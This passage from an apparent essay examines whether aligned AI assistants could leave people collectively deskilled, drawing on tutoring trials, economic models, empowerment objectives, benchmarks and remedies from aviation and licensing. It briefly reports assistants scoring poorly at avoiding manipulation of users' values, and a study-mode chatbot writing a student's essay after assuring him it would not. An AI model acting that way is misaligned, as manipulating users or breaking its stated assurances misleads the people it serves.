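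In 2024 the three published a conference paper, *Intent-aligned AI Systems Must Optimize for Agency Preservation*. They are more cautious in its abstract, writing only that agency "may need to be separated" from other objectives, although in the introduction they still hold that the loss comes by design. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) cites the idea approvingly, and *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support human agency, cites the original. Neither citation is independent evidence that the effect is real.

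Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems, rather than people, to evaluate what AI does to human agency, because people's judgements can be influenced. But this would hand AI one of the most important judgements a society could make, and people who had delegated it for a few generations would have trouble noticing if the AI had misunderstood agency.

### A thousand sensible decisions

A society can also lose abilities through decisions that benefit each person who makes them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a society has 1,000 people who can each hand some skilled work over to an AI. Anyone who does so gains 5 units of benefit from saved time and better results. But each decision to delegate also leaves the society with one fewer person who can teach the work, check the AI or take over in an emergency, so every member, including the person who delegated, loses 0.02 units.

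| Number who delegate | Effect on each person who delegates | Effect on each person who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.98 | −0.02 |
| 250 | 0 | −5 |
| 500 | −5 | −10 |
| 999 | −14.98 | −19.98 |
| 1,000 | −15 | (nobody left) |

Each person is 4.98 better off delegating than not, whatever the others do. Each assistant therefore rightly advises its user to delegate, and it can be completely honest about where this leads. If all 1,000 people follow the advice, each gains 5 but loses 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, and so ends up 15 worse off than if nobody had delegated. The last person to hold out would be worse off than everyone else, so her assistant would also have good reason to advise her to delegate.

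Each system here is aligned with its user. The result can hold even for considered preferences, because a well-informed person who cares mainly about herself would still delegate. If she cared about each other person's loss a quarter as much as her own, she would refuse, because her delegating makes the other 999 people lose a total of 19.98. Very public-spirited people could therefore avoid the problem without any agreement. A single AI that served all 1,000 people could also avoid it, because it would compare a gain of 5 with a total loss of 20 and advise against even the first delegation.

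*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a full economic model with a similar structure. In the model, people make good decisions by combining general knowledge, which the community shares, with knowledge of their own circumstances. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (Stone Center, 2026), a plain summary from the MIT centre that published the model, gives the example of an investor who needs to know how shares and government bonds work and how much risk she can tolerate. People usually gain both kinds of knowledge at once, and in doing so they add a little to the community's shared knowledge.

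A working paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, which has not been peer reviewed, models an AI that gives people advice suited to their circumstances. People then put less effort into learning, and the shared stock of general knowledge stops growing. If they cut their effort sharply enough and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, although the personal advice remains excellent. Making the AI more accurate can then leave people worse off. These results follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence of what is happening now.

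*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) makes five objections to this model. The model divides knowledge into fixed kinds, it assumes that AI can't produce general knowledge, and its predicted collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort, which nobody has measured. People have also raised similar alarms about earlier technologies, and the proposed remedy is politically infeasible. The objection about effort seems the most damaging, because without that measurement nobody can tell whether the real economy is near the point of collapse. The objection about AI producing knowledge matters less for enfeeblement than for economic welfare, because if AI made all the discoveries people used to make, people might lack for nothing and still not understand the world.

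Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in a given period of the model is identical and that the model has no overlapping generations. Robbins argues that adding them would change the results about stability. Real societies have older people who can pass on what they know, and some people who like learning more than others do. Both could slow a decline, though the older people help only if they teach someone before they retire.

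### Could the assistants make a deal?

If every assistant can predict that its user will otherwise lose 15, the assistants might negotiate on their users' behalf. Suppose they drafted an agreement not to delegate that took effect only if all 1,000 people signed. If anyone refused, everyone would delegate, so each person would be choosing between 0 and −15. Aligned assistants should advise their users to sign, and Davidson's optimism about AI and cooperation would be justified in this case.

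If everyone had to sign, one person could block the agreement or demand payment for signing. A threshold of 900 signatures would avoid that, but it would tempt people to stay out. If exactly 900 people signed, the 100 who stayed out and delegated would each end up 3 better off than at the start, while those who signed would each end up 2 worse off. An assistant loyal to its user would try to get her into the 100. The smallest agreement that would benefit its members has 251 people, each only 0.02 better off than if everyone delegated. So the assistants could probably reach some agreement, but a good one would need a rule that made people join.

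People's gains also differ in practice. Someone with a disability might gain 25 from delegating, which is more than the total loss of 20, and a sensible agreement would exempt her. Others would then claim exemptions they didn't deserve. Someone would have to check that people kept practising as promised, and enforcement would have to continue after the people who understood its purpose had died.

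A government could impose a rule instead. According to Stone Center, the model of Acemoglu and colleagues supports a temporary moratorium on AI agents while shared knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Such a rule would bind everyone, but it would also withhold good advice from people who need it, such as a patient choosing a treatment. A cap seems blunt, because only some people need to have the knowledge it would protect.

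The problem may cost less to solve than it seems to in the example, since a society probably doesn't need everyone to keep every skill. Suppose the 1,000 people would be safe if 50 of them stayed in practice. Paying those 50 people 5 each for what they gave up would cost 250, or 0.25 per person across the whole group. An ordinary government seems well able to arrange an agreement of that size, let alone one with AI advisers. But someone would still have to know which 50 people were needed, and for which skills.

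### The claim that survives

The claim that people will become enfeebled even if AI is aligned is too strong. It fails for an AI that serves the considered preferences of everyone together, has a stable view of what those preferences are, and can get people to cooperate. Aligned assistants could also negotiate an agreement, which is another reason to say "may" rather than "will". The loss might not be permanent either, because aligned AI would still be available to teach.

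Because people's preferences adapt to their circumstances ("adaptive preferences"), an AI might follow their considered preferences at every stage and still lead them to a way of life their grandparents would have hated. This doesn't provide a second, stronger claim, since whether the outcome is a harm depends on whose preferences matter, and people could disagree about that even if they knew everything about the AI.

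A narrower claim still holds. If AI does most important work better than people, and each system faithfully serves its own user, people may collectively lose abilities that most of them would, on reflection, want their society to keep, unless they make a binding commitment to keep enough people in practice.

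## Designing AI that keeps its users capable

A society could pay for training to keep enough people in practice, and AI systems might also give people practice while they work. Most designs for this make users do some of the thinking before they get an answer. Others reward the AI for widening people's options, limit how much it should do for them, or try to exercise their capacity to care about things.

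### Making people decide first

The simplest design puts a small obstacle between the user and the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of these obstacles, which they called cognitive forcing. Participants swapped ingredients to make a meal lower in carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the advice, some had to click to see it, and others had to wait for it. These participants relied less on wrong advice than people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard.

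The experiment measured overreliance, so it doesn't show whether anyone kept a skill. A grid operator who had to write down his own plan before seeing the AI's would get some practice even if the AI's plan was always better. But after a thousand days of seeing the AI do better, he might write down the first plan that came to mind, since the design can't make him think about his answer.

### The school mathematics trial

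Tutoring software goes further by giving hints instead of the answer. The fullest test of this idea is a trial by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025). Their earlier working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail.

Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school took part in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both parts counted towards the students' grades. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions, which differed only during practice:

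- *No AI.* Students had their notes and textbook.
- *Plain chatbot.* Students also had GPT-4, with the practice problem already loaded and an instruction to help them solve it.
- *Guarded tutor.* Students had GPT-4 with longer instructions. These contained the correct solution and the mistakes teachers expected, and told the model to ask for the student's own work first, give small hints, and never provide the full solution.

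The scores below are out of 100. The score for each of the two AI groups is the average score of the group without AI plus the estimated effect of the AI.

| Group | Practice | Unaided exam |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. The guarded tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent and had no detectable effect on exam scores. The estimated effect on the exam was a loss of 0.4 points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so a small harm or benefit is still possible.

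Evidence from Bastani and colleagues suggests that students copied the plain chatbot's answers rather than learning wrong methods from it. The chatbot was right only 51 per cent of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times. Its mistakes in reasoning lowered students' practice scores, but there was no sign that they lowered scores on the matching exam problems, as would be expected if students had learned the faulty methods. Students also missed simple arithmetic errors that they could probably have caught by reading carefully, and their most common message was a request for the answer.

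The students misjudged how the tools had affected them. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those with the guarded tutor thought they had done significantly better than they would have without it. This matters for enfeeblement because a person who can't tell she is losing a skill has no reason to ask for a different assistant.

The guarded tutor prevented most of the harm, but its students did no better on the exam than students with a textbook, even though their practice scores were more than twice as high. They were probably still relying on the hints for part of the work. The trial also can't separate the effect of the hints from that of giving the tutor the right answers, since the plain chatbot had neither. The exam came at the end of the same session, so it measured what students could do within an hour of practising, as in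 several of the trials on programming and fractions.

A plain chatbot doesn't always do harm. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) let students use ordinary ChatGPT for an essay, and the students' unaided test scores rose. Of these students, 44 per cent used it to explain difficult concepts and only 16 per cent to draft text. The essay required them to understand something, whereas a student with a mathematics problem may only want the answer.

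### Learning modes

In July 2025 OpenAI added a "study mode" to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), it asks guiding questions, gives hints and sets short quizzes at the user's level. Leah Belsky, who runs the company's education work, said that "learning requires friction," as Langreo (2025) reported in *What Teachers Should Know About ChatGPT's New Study Mode Feature*. Anthropic's Learning Mode and Google's Guided Learning, from the same year, work similarly.

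Few outsiders have tested these modes. For *TeachLM* (2025), Perczel, Chow and Demszky held dozens of conversations with all three and found their teaching "rudimentary". The modes often gave answers away, relied on multiple-choice questions, and tended to reword a problem when a user was confused instead of finding out why. Perczel and Chow work for a tutoring company, and the paper presents a rival model trained on the company's lessons. They also describe the test as informal, and it involved no students.

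In *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026), written for the education website Edutopia, a college writing teacher reports that study mode caught a deliberate mistake in scientific notation and guided him through correcting it. It did much worse with an essay. Despite an initial assurance that it would not write the essay for him, it supplied a thesis statement with blanks to fill in, then rewrote his opening paragraph as an "example". One teacher's experience proves little about students in general, but it suggests that withholding the answer is easier in mathematics, where there is a definite answer, than in writing, where almost any useful suggestion does some of the student's work.

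The only randomized test of study mode described so far comes from OpenAI itself. *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports early results from more than 300 college students preparing for two exams. Students with access to study mode scored about 15 per cent higher in microeconomics than students who used the web without AI. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. OpenAI says technical problems cut into study time for that exam.

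Even the microeconomics result doesn't show that the guiding questions helped, because no group used ordinary ChatGPT. Contractor and Reyes found a benefit from ordinary ChatGPT, so some or all of the gain might have come from simply having a chatbot. A three-group trial like the one in Turkey could settle this.

OpenAI has since worked with researchers at Stanford and the University of Tartu to develop its own measures of learning over time, and is trying them out with nearly 20,000 Estonian students over several months. The measures cover persistence and memory over months, which a study of lost skill ought to measure, and some of the tests come from third parties. A blogger at Durham University, in *OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, is suspicious of a company that invents a new measure to show that its product works. It would help if researchers without a stake in ChatGPT ran the tests.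 Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) noted that OpenAI had published no long-term results when it announced the measures in March 2026.

Students may not cooperate with a tutor that withholds answers. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, compared 9,490 conversations from tutoring benchmarks and from chatbots that real students used. In the benchmarks, students nearly always followed the tutor's hints. Real students often ignored a question, changed the subject or demanded the answer. In one conversation, the chatbot kept giving hints but gave in when the student insisted. Students can ignore a chatbot without the social consequences of ignoring a human tutor. Neagu and colleagues don't think this behavior is always bad, since a student who is checking one step may not need a lesson.

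The help students say they want from AI may depend on how researchers ask. In the survey reported in *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (2026), 68 per cent of students preferred direct help, while 62 per cent of educators preferred hints. But when students in *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (2026) reflected on how AI could help them learn, they described a tutor that would question them and make them explain their answers. The two studies involved different students, who may simply have disagreed, but they may also have been reporting different kinds of preference. An assistant aligned with students' present preferences would give them the code, while one aligned with their considered preferences would ask them to try first.

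### Rewarding an AI for people's options

Tutors need to know what a person is trying to learn. Some researchers have looked for an objective that would protect people's control over their lives without requiring the AI to know their goals. Their main candidate is empowerment, which in machine learning measures how many distinguishable future states an agent can bring about by its own actions. Formally, it is the maximum mutual information between the actions, A, and the later state, S′:

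E = max I(A; S′) = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

H(S′) is an observer's uncertainty about the later state before learning what the person did, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains after learning it. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose among the available actions.

Suppose a woman is in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room. If she is equally likely to take any of them, an observer needs two yes-or-no questions to find out where she went, or none if he saw which door she took. Her empowerment is therefore log₂ 4 − 0 = 2 bits. It falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, if two of the doors lead to the same room. If every door leads to a random room, her choice makes no difference and her empowerment is 0.

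*AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du and colleagues, 2020) proposed that assistants should try to increase a person's empowerment. An assistant that guesses a person's goal can get in her way if it guesses wrong, but one that clears obstacles around her is useful wherever she wants to go. Empowerment is hard to calculate in realistic settings, so Du and colleagues instead had the assistant simulate random actions by the person and measured how widely the results spread. An assistant trained this way helped people land a simulated spacecraft.

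Later work made the method practical in more complicated settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers and colleagues, 2024) applied it to a cooperative cooking game, among other tasks. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trained a coding assistant to fill in the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, most preferred it to an ordinary assistant. This design leaves decisions to the user, an advantage over agents that finish the whole job, but the assistant still writes the predictable parts, which beginners often need to practise.

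Empowerment has a more serious gap as a protection against enfeeblement. An assistant that carries out any wish gives its user enormous empowerment, because each request reliably leads to a different result. Meanwhile, her own skill can disappear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman can repair four kinds of household fault before she gets an AI assistant with a robot body.

| Time | What she can bring about with the assistant | What she can bring about alone |
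|---|---|---|
| First year | 16 outcomes (4 bits) | 4 outcomes (2 bits) |
| Tenth year | 32 outcomes (5 bits) | 1 outcome (0 bits) |

An assistant that maximizes its user's empowerment measures a steady rise from 4 bits to 5, but by the tenth year nothing she does on her own affects a fault.

Designers could close this gap by having the assistant count only what its user can do when the assistant is switched off. It would then need a model of how her skills grow with practice and fade without it, which the work described here doesn't include. If that were its only objective, it would push her to practice and never repair anything for her. A better rule might let it help freely as long as her unaided abilities stayed above a minimum, but someone would have to choose which abilities to protect this way. Counting states can't guide that choice, because being able to turn off the gas in an emergency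 adds no more bits than being able to rehang a door.

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* suggests a different safeguard, which is to set fixed limits on how far an AI may influence people's values. Such limits would make it harder for an assistant to talk its user out of wanting to repair things, but they wouldn't stop her from forgetting how to do it.

An assistant that empowers one person can weaken others. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) placed several simulated people in a small grid world and found that an assistant maximizing one person's empowerment could greatly reduce another's influence. This is a problem for any society in which each assistant works for its own user, even if nobody loses a skill.

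### Tests and written rules for assistants

Companies already shape how assistants behave through training and written principles, so another approach is to test that behaviour directly. HumanAgencyBench, which Sturgeon and colleagues published in 2025, scores how well an assistant supports its user's agency on six dimensions:

- asking clarifying questions when a request is incomplete
- avoiding manipulation of the user's values
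- correcting misinformation
- leaving important decisions to the user
- encouraging learning
- maintaining social boundaries

Other language models write the simulated users' messages, screen them and grade the answers. Sturgeon and colleagues found low to moderate support for agency, with large differences between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. More capable models didn't consistently score higher, so developers can't expect the problem to disappear as they improve their systems.

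Encouraging learning and leaving decisions to the user are the behaviors most directly related to enfeeblement. The test has no real users, though, and like the tutoring benchmarks, it grades what the assistant does. The conversations that Neagu and colleagues studied show how much this can differ from what real people do with a tutor. An assistant could get full marks for offering a lesson that its users always skip. The scores are also for 2025 models, which their developers have since replaced.

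The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct the company wants its model to have, treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, and Claude can simply write it. The situation is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't good for them. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to.

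This standard is close to what Gabriel's scheme would call alignment with considered preferences, with some concern for wellbeing. It handles ordinary cases sensibly, letting the baker hand over her accounts if she really didn't want to understand them and having Claude explain them if she did. Her case also shows its weakness, since people who hand over a little more each year may endorse every step. Claude would also have to recognize a gradual change from what it knows of a person's past, which in many conversations is very little.

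The constitution also compares healthy dependence on AI for knowledge to relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, where the source is reliable and people's trust responds to how reliable it is. This is a good standard for avoiding overreliance. The operators in the imagined control room would meet it, because their AI deserves their trust, but they would still lose their skills.

A written standard is evidence of what a company wants, but not of how well the model meets it. Sharma and colleagues' figures on disempowering conversations come from December 2025, before Anthropic published this version, so they can't show whether it made a difference. Repeating their study would be a reasonable test.

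### Design for care

Everything so far assumes that people risk losing skill, knowledge or options. Rousse thinks the deeper loss would be their capacity to care, and wants AI that gets its users to exercise this capacity.

He starts from the writer Brian Christian's argument that the relationship between AI systems and people is coming to resemble caregiving. Engineers once programmed behaviour by hand. Later they designed rewards, then had systems learn from demonstrations, and then from people's judgements about which of two results was better. Such training is a little like bringing up a child who will have to act independently. Christian also expects the roles to reverse, with AI looking after people once it becomes the more capable party. On his account, enfeeblement would result from a caregiver spoiling the person in its care. A good caregiver sometimes puts what is good for that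 person ahead of what they want at the moment.

Rousse adds that a caregiver should help people care about things for themselves. He divides caring into four skills. In an example from Sharma and colleagues' study, someone asks an AI to write a public comment against clearing a forest, and this case can show how an assistant might exercise each skill.

| Skill | What it means | What the assistant might do |
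|---|---|---|
| Receptivity | Being struck by something that matters before working out whether it is useful | Mention parts of the plan she didn't ask about, and leave her to notice what bothers her |
| Linguistic articulation | Turning a vague unease into words that other people can act on | Ask what she would miss about the forest, and help with her draft instead of writing one |
| Commitment under uncertainty | Taking a stand without a guarantee that it will work | Explain what is at stake without calculating whether objecting is worth her time |
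| Conscientious coordination | Making requests and promises, and holding one another to them | Suggest that she contact her neighbours herself |

Rousse uses "catering" to describe the present practice, in which an AI gives people whatever they ask for. He wants designers to replace it with "caring" and proposes judging a system by whether it supports or replaces the user's own work in each of these four areas. Scheduling assistants illustrate his concern about coordination. If two people's assistants arrange and rearrange their meetings, neither person ever has to apologize for cancelling.

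The woman asked for help because she had no time, so if the assistant answers with questions, she may not submit a comment about the forest at all. Rousse would presumably reply that a comment she had no part in isn't much of a commitment, but the planning office counts comments, and the forest might be better off with one. His proposal therefore suits some requests much better than others, and he doesn't say how an assistant should tell them apart.

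It would also leave Russell's problem unsolved. People could be receptive, articulate and committed to one another and still be unable to restart a power grid. Rousse's four skills might give them a motive to learn how, since people who care about their town have a reason to want someone in it to understand the electricity supply. Nobody has tested whether an assistant built this way makes people care more about anything.

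### Switching the friction off

In the Turkish trial, each classroom using AI had a teacher and a staff member present to stop students from opening other websites. A student at home can turn study mode off mid-conversation, and OpenAI lists this as one of the mode's key features. The company plans to train study mode's behaviour directly into its main models, which might make it harder to avoid. An adult who wants an answer would probably resent that, often with good reason.

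She could also go to a competitor. Students prefer direct help, at least when asked about a programming tool, and Buçinca and colleagues' participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best. If a company made its assistant a little more demanding, its rivals could advertise that theirs just does the work. The users most likely to stay would be those who already wanted to learn. The same problem arises in the example of the 1,000 people, where each person does better by delegating, no matter what the others do.

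An employer or a school can require the demanding version, and has reason to if it will need skilled people later. A grid company that expects its AI to fail occasionally might insist that operators write their own plan first. If the AI never fails, the company pays for slower work without gaining anything it can sell.

Keeping users capable also doesn't preserve their leverage. An excellent AI tutor could keep the grid operators able to run the network by hand, but it couldn't make the company need them.

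## Cultural and institutional remedies

In *Human Compatible*, Russell concludes that the solution to enfeeblement "seems to be cultural, not technical." He calls for a movement to turn people's ideals and preferences towards autonomy, agency and ability, and away from self-indulgence and dependency. He compares this to a modern, cultural version of ancient Sparta's military ethos.

Russell concedes that a cultural remedy would take "human preference engineering on a global scale" and radical changes in how society works. He adds that, to avoid making things worse, people might need superintelligent machines to help them shape the solution and find the right balance for each person. The proposal fills only one paragraph. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he wondered what kind of culture would produce adults who "retain curiosity and autonomy and vigor", but didn't offer an answer.

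### A modern Sparta

Sparta is a closer parallel to how people might live among capable machines than Russell suggests, but also a less encouraging one. Spartan citizens trained hard even though a subject people, the helots, did all their farming for them. Their training had a practical purpose, though, because they had wars to fight and feared that the helots would revolt. The state also made training compulsory for boys from about the age of seven. Even so, the citizens still depended on the helots for food.

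Russell asks for something harder, that people value effort even after its practical reward has gone. Elsewhere in the book, he disputes the economist John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that the instinct to strive would gradually disappear once people no longer had to work. Russell argues that striving and enjoyment are often inseparable, and that climbing Everest is different from taking a helicopter to the top. Cosmos Institute's *In Defense of Self-Direction* adds that people who live by others' choices, however wise, miss the self-knowledge that comes from making difficult decisions.

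These are good reasons to do something difficult, but not to study power engineering. A society whose members all took up mountaineering could still be as helpless in a blackout as the passengers on Russell's cruise ship. Rousse calls the cultural remedy a helpful start, but thinks it should protect people's capacity to care about things.

Whether the remedy is paternalistic depends on how people carry it out. Parents and schools already shape what children want, and Russell notes that businesses routinely do the same to adults through advertising. An open campaign for self-reliance that people could ignore would be no worse than these, but one that bypassed their judgement would be open to Wright's objection that it treats their choices merely as a means to their own good. A Spartan contempt for dependency would also be hard on people who can't avoid it, including disabled people who need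 AI to live an ordinary life.

A machine that promoted a global culture of autonomy might do so by manipulating people's preferences. Early in the book, Russell describes how social media algorithms that select content learned to change users' preferences, because it is easier to keep predictable users clicking. He expects future regulation to prohibit designs that consistently manipulate preferences, so regulators would have to decide whether to allow a machine that did this for a better cause.

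People would also need to judge whether the machines' idea of autonomy was good. They could do this best before they had handed over much of their thinking, but superintelligent machines might not exist by then. The machines' help would be less worrying if people needed less of it each year, as a patient learning to walk again needs less help from a physiotherapist, because a culture that machines had to maintain forever would be another form of dependence.

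### Work that needs a person

Russell makes a more practical proposal in an earlier chapter, as an answer to unemployment. If machines take over routine physical and mental work, he expects most people to earn a living from services that only people can provide, or that customers prefer to get from people. His examples include tutors, psychotherapists, companions and carers. He rejects retraining everyone as a data scientist because the world might need five or ten million of them, while roughly a billion jobs are at risk.

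He wants research and training to make interpersonal work more effective and better paid. In his view, childcare workers earn little partly because nobody really knows how to do the job well, whereas orthopaedic surgeons can draw on centuries of research into the human body. He imagines new professions, such as "life architects" who help people plan their lives, and experts in curiosity or personal resilience. He told Chojnowski that this would require a major shift in science, which has concentrated almost entirely on the physical and biological world. He thinks reforming research and education would take decades.

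Interpersonal work could preserve some of the abilities and motivation that enfeeblement threatens. Carers and tutors have to use their judgement, and people whom others need have a reason to stay involved in the world. Experts in curiosity might help others want to learn. But none of this work would give people the skills to keep a power grid running, and fewer people might understand the grid if universities moved money and students from the physical sciences to the human sciences.

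The proposal also relies on customers continuing to prefer people to machines. Russell says society should think twice before allowing machines into these roles, but many people already ask chatbots for advice about their relationships. Even if the work survived, it would give workers limited leverage, because a strike by life architects would have little effect on a power company.

### What chess players show

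Nearly thirty years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, people still study chess, enter tournaments and watch grandmasters who would lose to a program on a phone. Many players use such programs to improve. The game has stayed popular without a worldwide movement to protect it, which is evidence against Russell's fear that the desire to learn will fade quickly.

Chess is weaker evidence than it seems, because it was never needed to run anything. Players kept nearly all their reasons for playing after computers overtook them. But most people who study power engineering want a job in it, and that reason could disappear.

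Skills that people once needed for work provide a better test. Horse riding and sailing have survived as pastimes, but people have mostly kept the parts they enjoy, so many riders can jump a fence but few can plough a field with a team of horses. A few enthusiasts might be enough to preserve a skill, but they need somewhere to practise, and hobbyists have nowhere to practise restarting a regional power grid. Amateur radio comes closer to what a society would need. Hobbyists pass an exam to get a licence, talk to one another for pleasure, and sometimes relay messages when other networks fail in a disaster.

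Competitive chess also has rules that let organizers ban a player who consults a program during a game, because spectators want to know which person is better. Chess players thus have an institution that protects human competition as well as a culture that admires it. Electricity customers want the lights to stay on and mostly don't care who or what balances the grid, so grid operators would need a law for similar protection.

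### Flying by hand

Airlines have worried about lost skill for years, because pilots must be ready to take over when automation fails. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reports data from three large airlines whose pilots flew manually for an average of less than five minutes per flight. At five minutes each time, a pilot who made 300 flights a year and had the controls on half of them would fly manually for 12.5 hours a year. These data don't measure how much skill pilots lose, but ICAO also cites a 2011 review by Puentes of studies suggesting that the movements and the thinking involved in flying both deteriorate without practice.

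Aviation regulators have responded largely with advice. EASA, the European aviation regulator, encourages airlines to emphasize manual flying in training and, when feasible, on ordinary flights. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has issued several similar recommendations. The FAA said in an early alert that airline policies should give all pilots suitable opportunities to practise, and noted that some may get fewer on flights with extra crew. Werfelman (2017), in *Maintaining Manual Skills*, describes a later alert in which the FAA urged airlines to encourage manual flying and let crews work out when it was safe. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) is also guidance.

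The regulators have reasons for not ordering pilots to fly by hand. Practice on a passenger flight carries some risk, and ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, recommended that airlines formally assess that risk. The FAA (2022) tells airlines to avoid blanket rules, such as always flying by hand in clear daylight, because captains should use their judgement. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. A pilot could meet a quota in calm weather and learn very little. But without an evidence-based minimum, an airline can't easily tell whether its pilots are practising enough.

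Advice may also have little effect. The FAA's *SAFO Survey for Training* asks operators what they have done about the 2017 alert, and the agency planned for 324 responses. The survey can show whether airlines changed their policies, but finding out whether pilots fly better would require testing them.

Institutions can go further by making training compulsory, as with the yearly restoration training for North American grid operators. The US Naval Academy, which had stopped teaching navigation by the stars, brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy could interfere with GPS. The academy could do this because some people still knew how to teach the subject.

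Practice is easier to sustain in aviation and the navy, however, because pilots and officers know that their equipment can fail. If an autopilot went decades without a pilot having to intervene, airlines would find it harder to justify the cost of practice.

### Examinations, licences and minimum crews

A law can give people a reason to learn a job even when AI does it better. Suppose the region in the power grid example requires three licensed operators in the control room on every shift. To get a licence, operators must restore a simulated network without AI, and they must pass the test again every two years. Because jobs depend on the test, students have a reason to learn the work and veterans have a reason to stay in practice.

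These rules would be much weaker separately. Few students would prepare for a hard exam that led to no job. If the region required three operators but didn't test them, the company could hire three people who only knew how to press "accept". And if licences lasted for life, an operator could still hold one in 2046 based on what she could do in 2026.

The staffing rule would also preserve some leverage, which training alone can't do. If the company can't legally run the grid without three licensed people, those people can stop it by walking out, even though the AI could run it without them. Their leverage would last only as long as the government kept and enforced the rule.

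Such rules can do harm. Licensed professionals benefit from keeping their numbers low and their fees high, and the fear of enfeeblement would give them a respectable excuse for doing so. Patients could also suffer if doctors had to read scans themselves when an AI would do it better. If the law instead required doctors to stay competent, a hospital could let the AI read patients' scans while doctors practiced on old ones with known results.

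Schools can similarly let students use AI for much of their work but exclude it from examinations. The main purpose may be to prevent cheating, but students who expect an unaided test also have a reason to practise without AI. The results can reveal a loss that students hadn't noticed, as in the Turkish mathematics trial.

### Noticing a decline in time

A government can't license every useful skill, so it needs to find out which abilities people are losing. The monitoring that Critch and Krueger propose would help, and it would cover interpersonal skills and physical health as well as mental abilities. Many countries already do a small part of this by testing children's reading and arithmetic.

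The cause of a decline may be harder to establish. Suppose reading scores fell by 5 per cent over ten years in which children started using AI, spent more time on their phones and missed months of school in a pandemic. Researchers couldn't tell from the scores alone how much of the fall was due to AI. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that much of the research on how the internet and media affect health is observational, which makes it hard to draw clear policy recommendations. Introducing AI to different schools at different times would help to separate the causes.

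General tests would also miss the loss of a specialized skill such as restarting a grid. The licensing test for grid operators would give a more useful warning if the region kept the test's difficulty constant and published the pass rate.

That warning has to come while there are still people who can teach. Suppose the last operators who learned to do the work by hand are 50 and will retire at 65. If a decline takes ten years to become clear, the region has only five years left to use them as teachers. It would be safer to start training successors before anyone has proved that skills are declining.

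### What each remedy can reach

Rules like these don't fit easily into Russell's contrast between cultural and technical solutions, although his "radical changes in how our society works" might include some of them. He isn't opposed to regulation. In the same chapter of *Human Compatible*, he notes that drug companies must show that their products are safe and effective before selling them, and he expects software companies to face rules too. The rules he discusses there govern how machines behave, but a society could also set standards for what some of its people must be able to do.

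The grid example involved four possible losses, and no single remedy deals well with all of them.

| Remedy | Practised skill | Knowledge passed on | Ability to govern the system | Will to take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A culture that admires competence | Helps, mainly with skills people enjoy | Helps if admired experts also teach | Helps if people take an interest in public systems | Helps most directly |
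| Compulsory practice | Helps directly | Helps only if newcomers take part | Little effect unless managers and regulators practise too | Little effect, and people may resent it |
| Examinations, licences and minimum crews | Help if people must retake the tests | Help by creating jobs for newcomers | Help if regulators must also qualify | Provide a career, but not necessarily any interest |
| Monitoring | Gives a warning | Gives a warning | Gives voters and officials evidence | Little effect |
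| Assistants that make users think | Help if users cooperate | Help some learners | Help people question advice | Uncertain |

The main weakness of a purely cultural remedy is that it puts the companies that adopt it at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose that keeping operators in practice adds 2 per cent to a power company's costs, and that companies in its market make a profit of 3 per cent. A company that trained its operators out of conviction would have about 1 per cent left, and its rivals could undercut it. It could survive if enough customers would pay more for electricity from a company with skilled staff. If the law required every company to train its operators, they could all raise their prices by about 2 per cent and none would be at a disadvantage.

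Laws that require people to keep practising a skill work best when competitors can't avoid them. Power grids, hospitals and courts serve particular places, and governments already regulate them closely. Software companies can sell from abroad, so a country that made its programmers write some code by hand might just import more software. Fortunately, many of the services a society most needs to control are local, although all of them use software too.

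Laws also need some cultural support, but much less than Russell's movement would require. Few people enjoy fire drills, but tolerance is enough to keep them going. A licensing rule for grid operators would similarly need the public to tolerate it and a small number of officials and engineers to understand its purpose.

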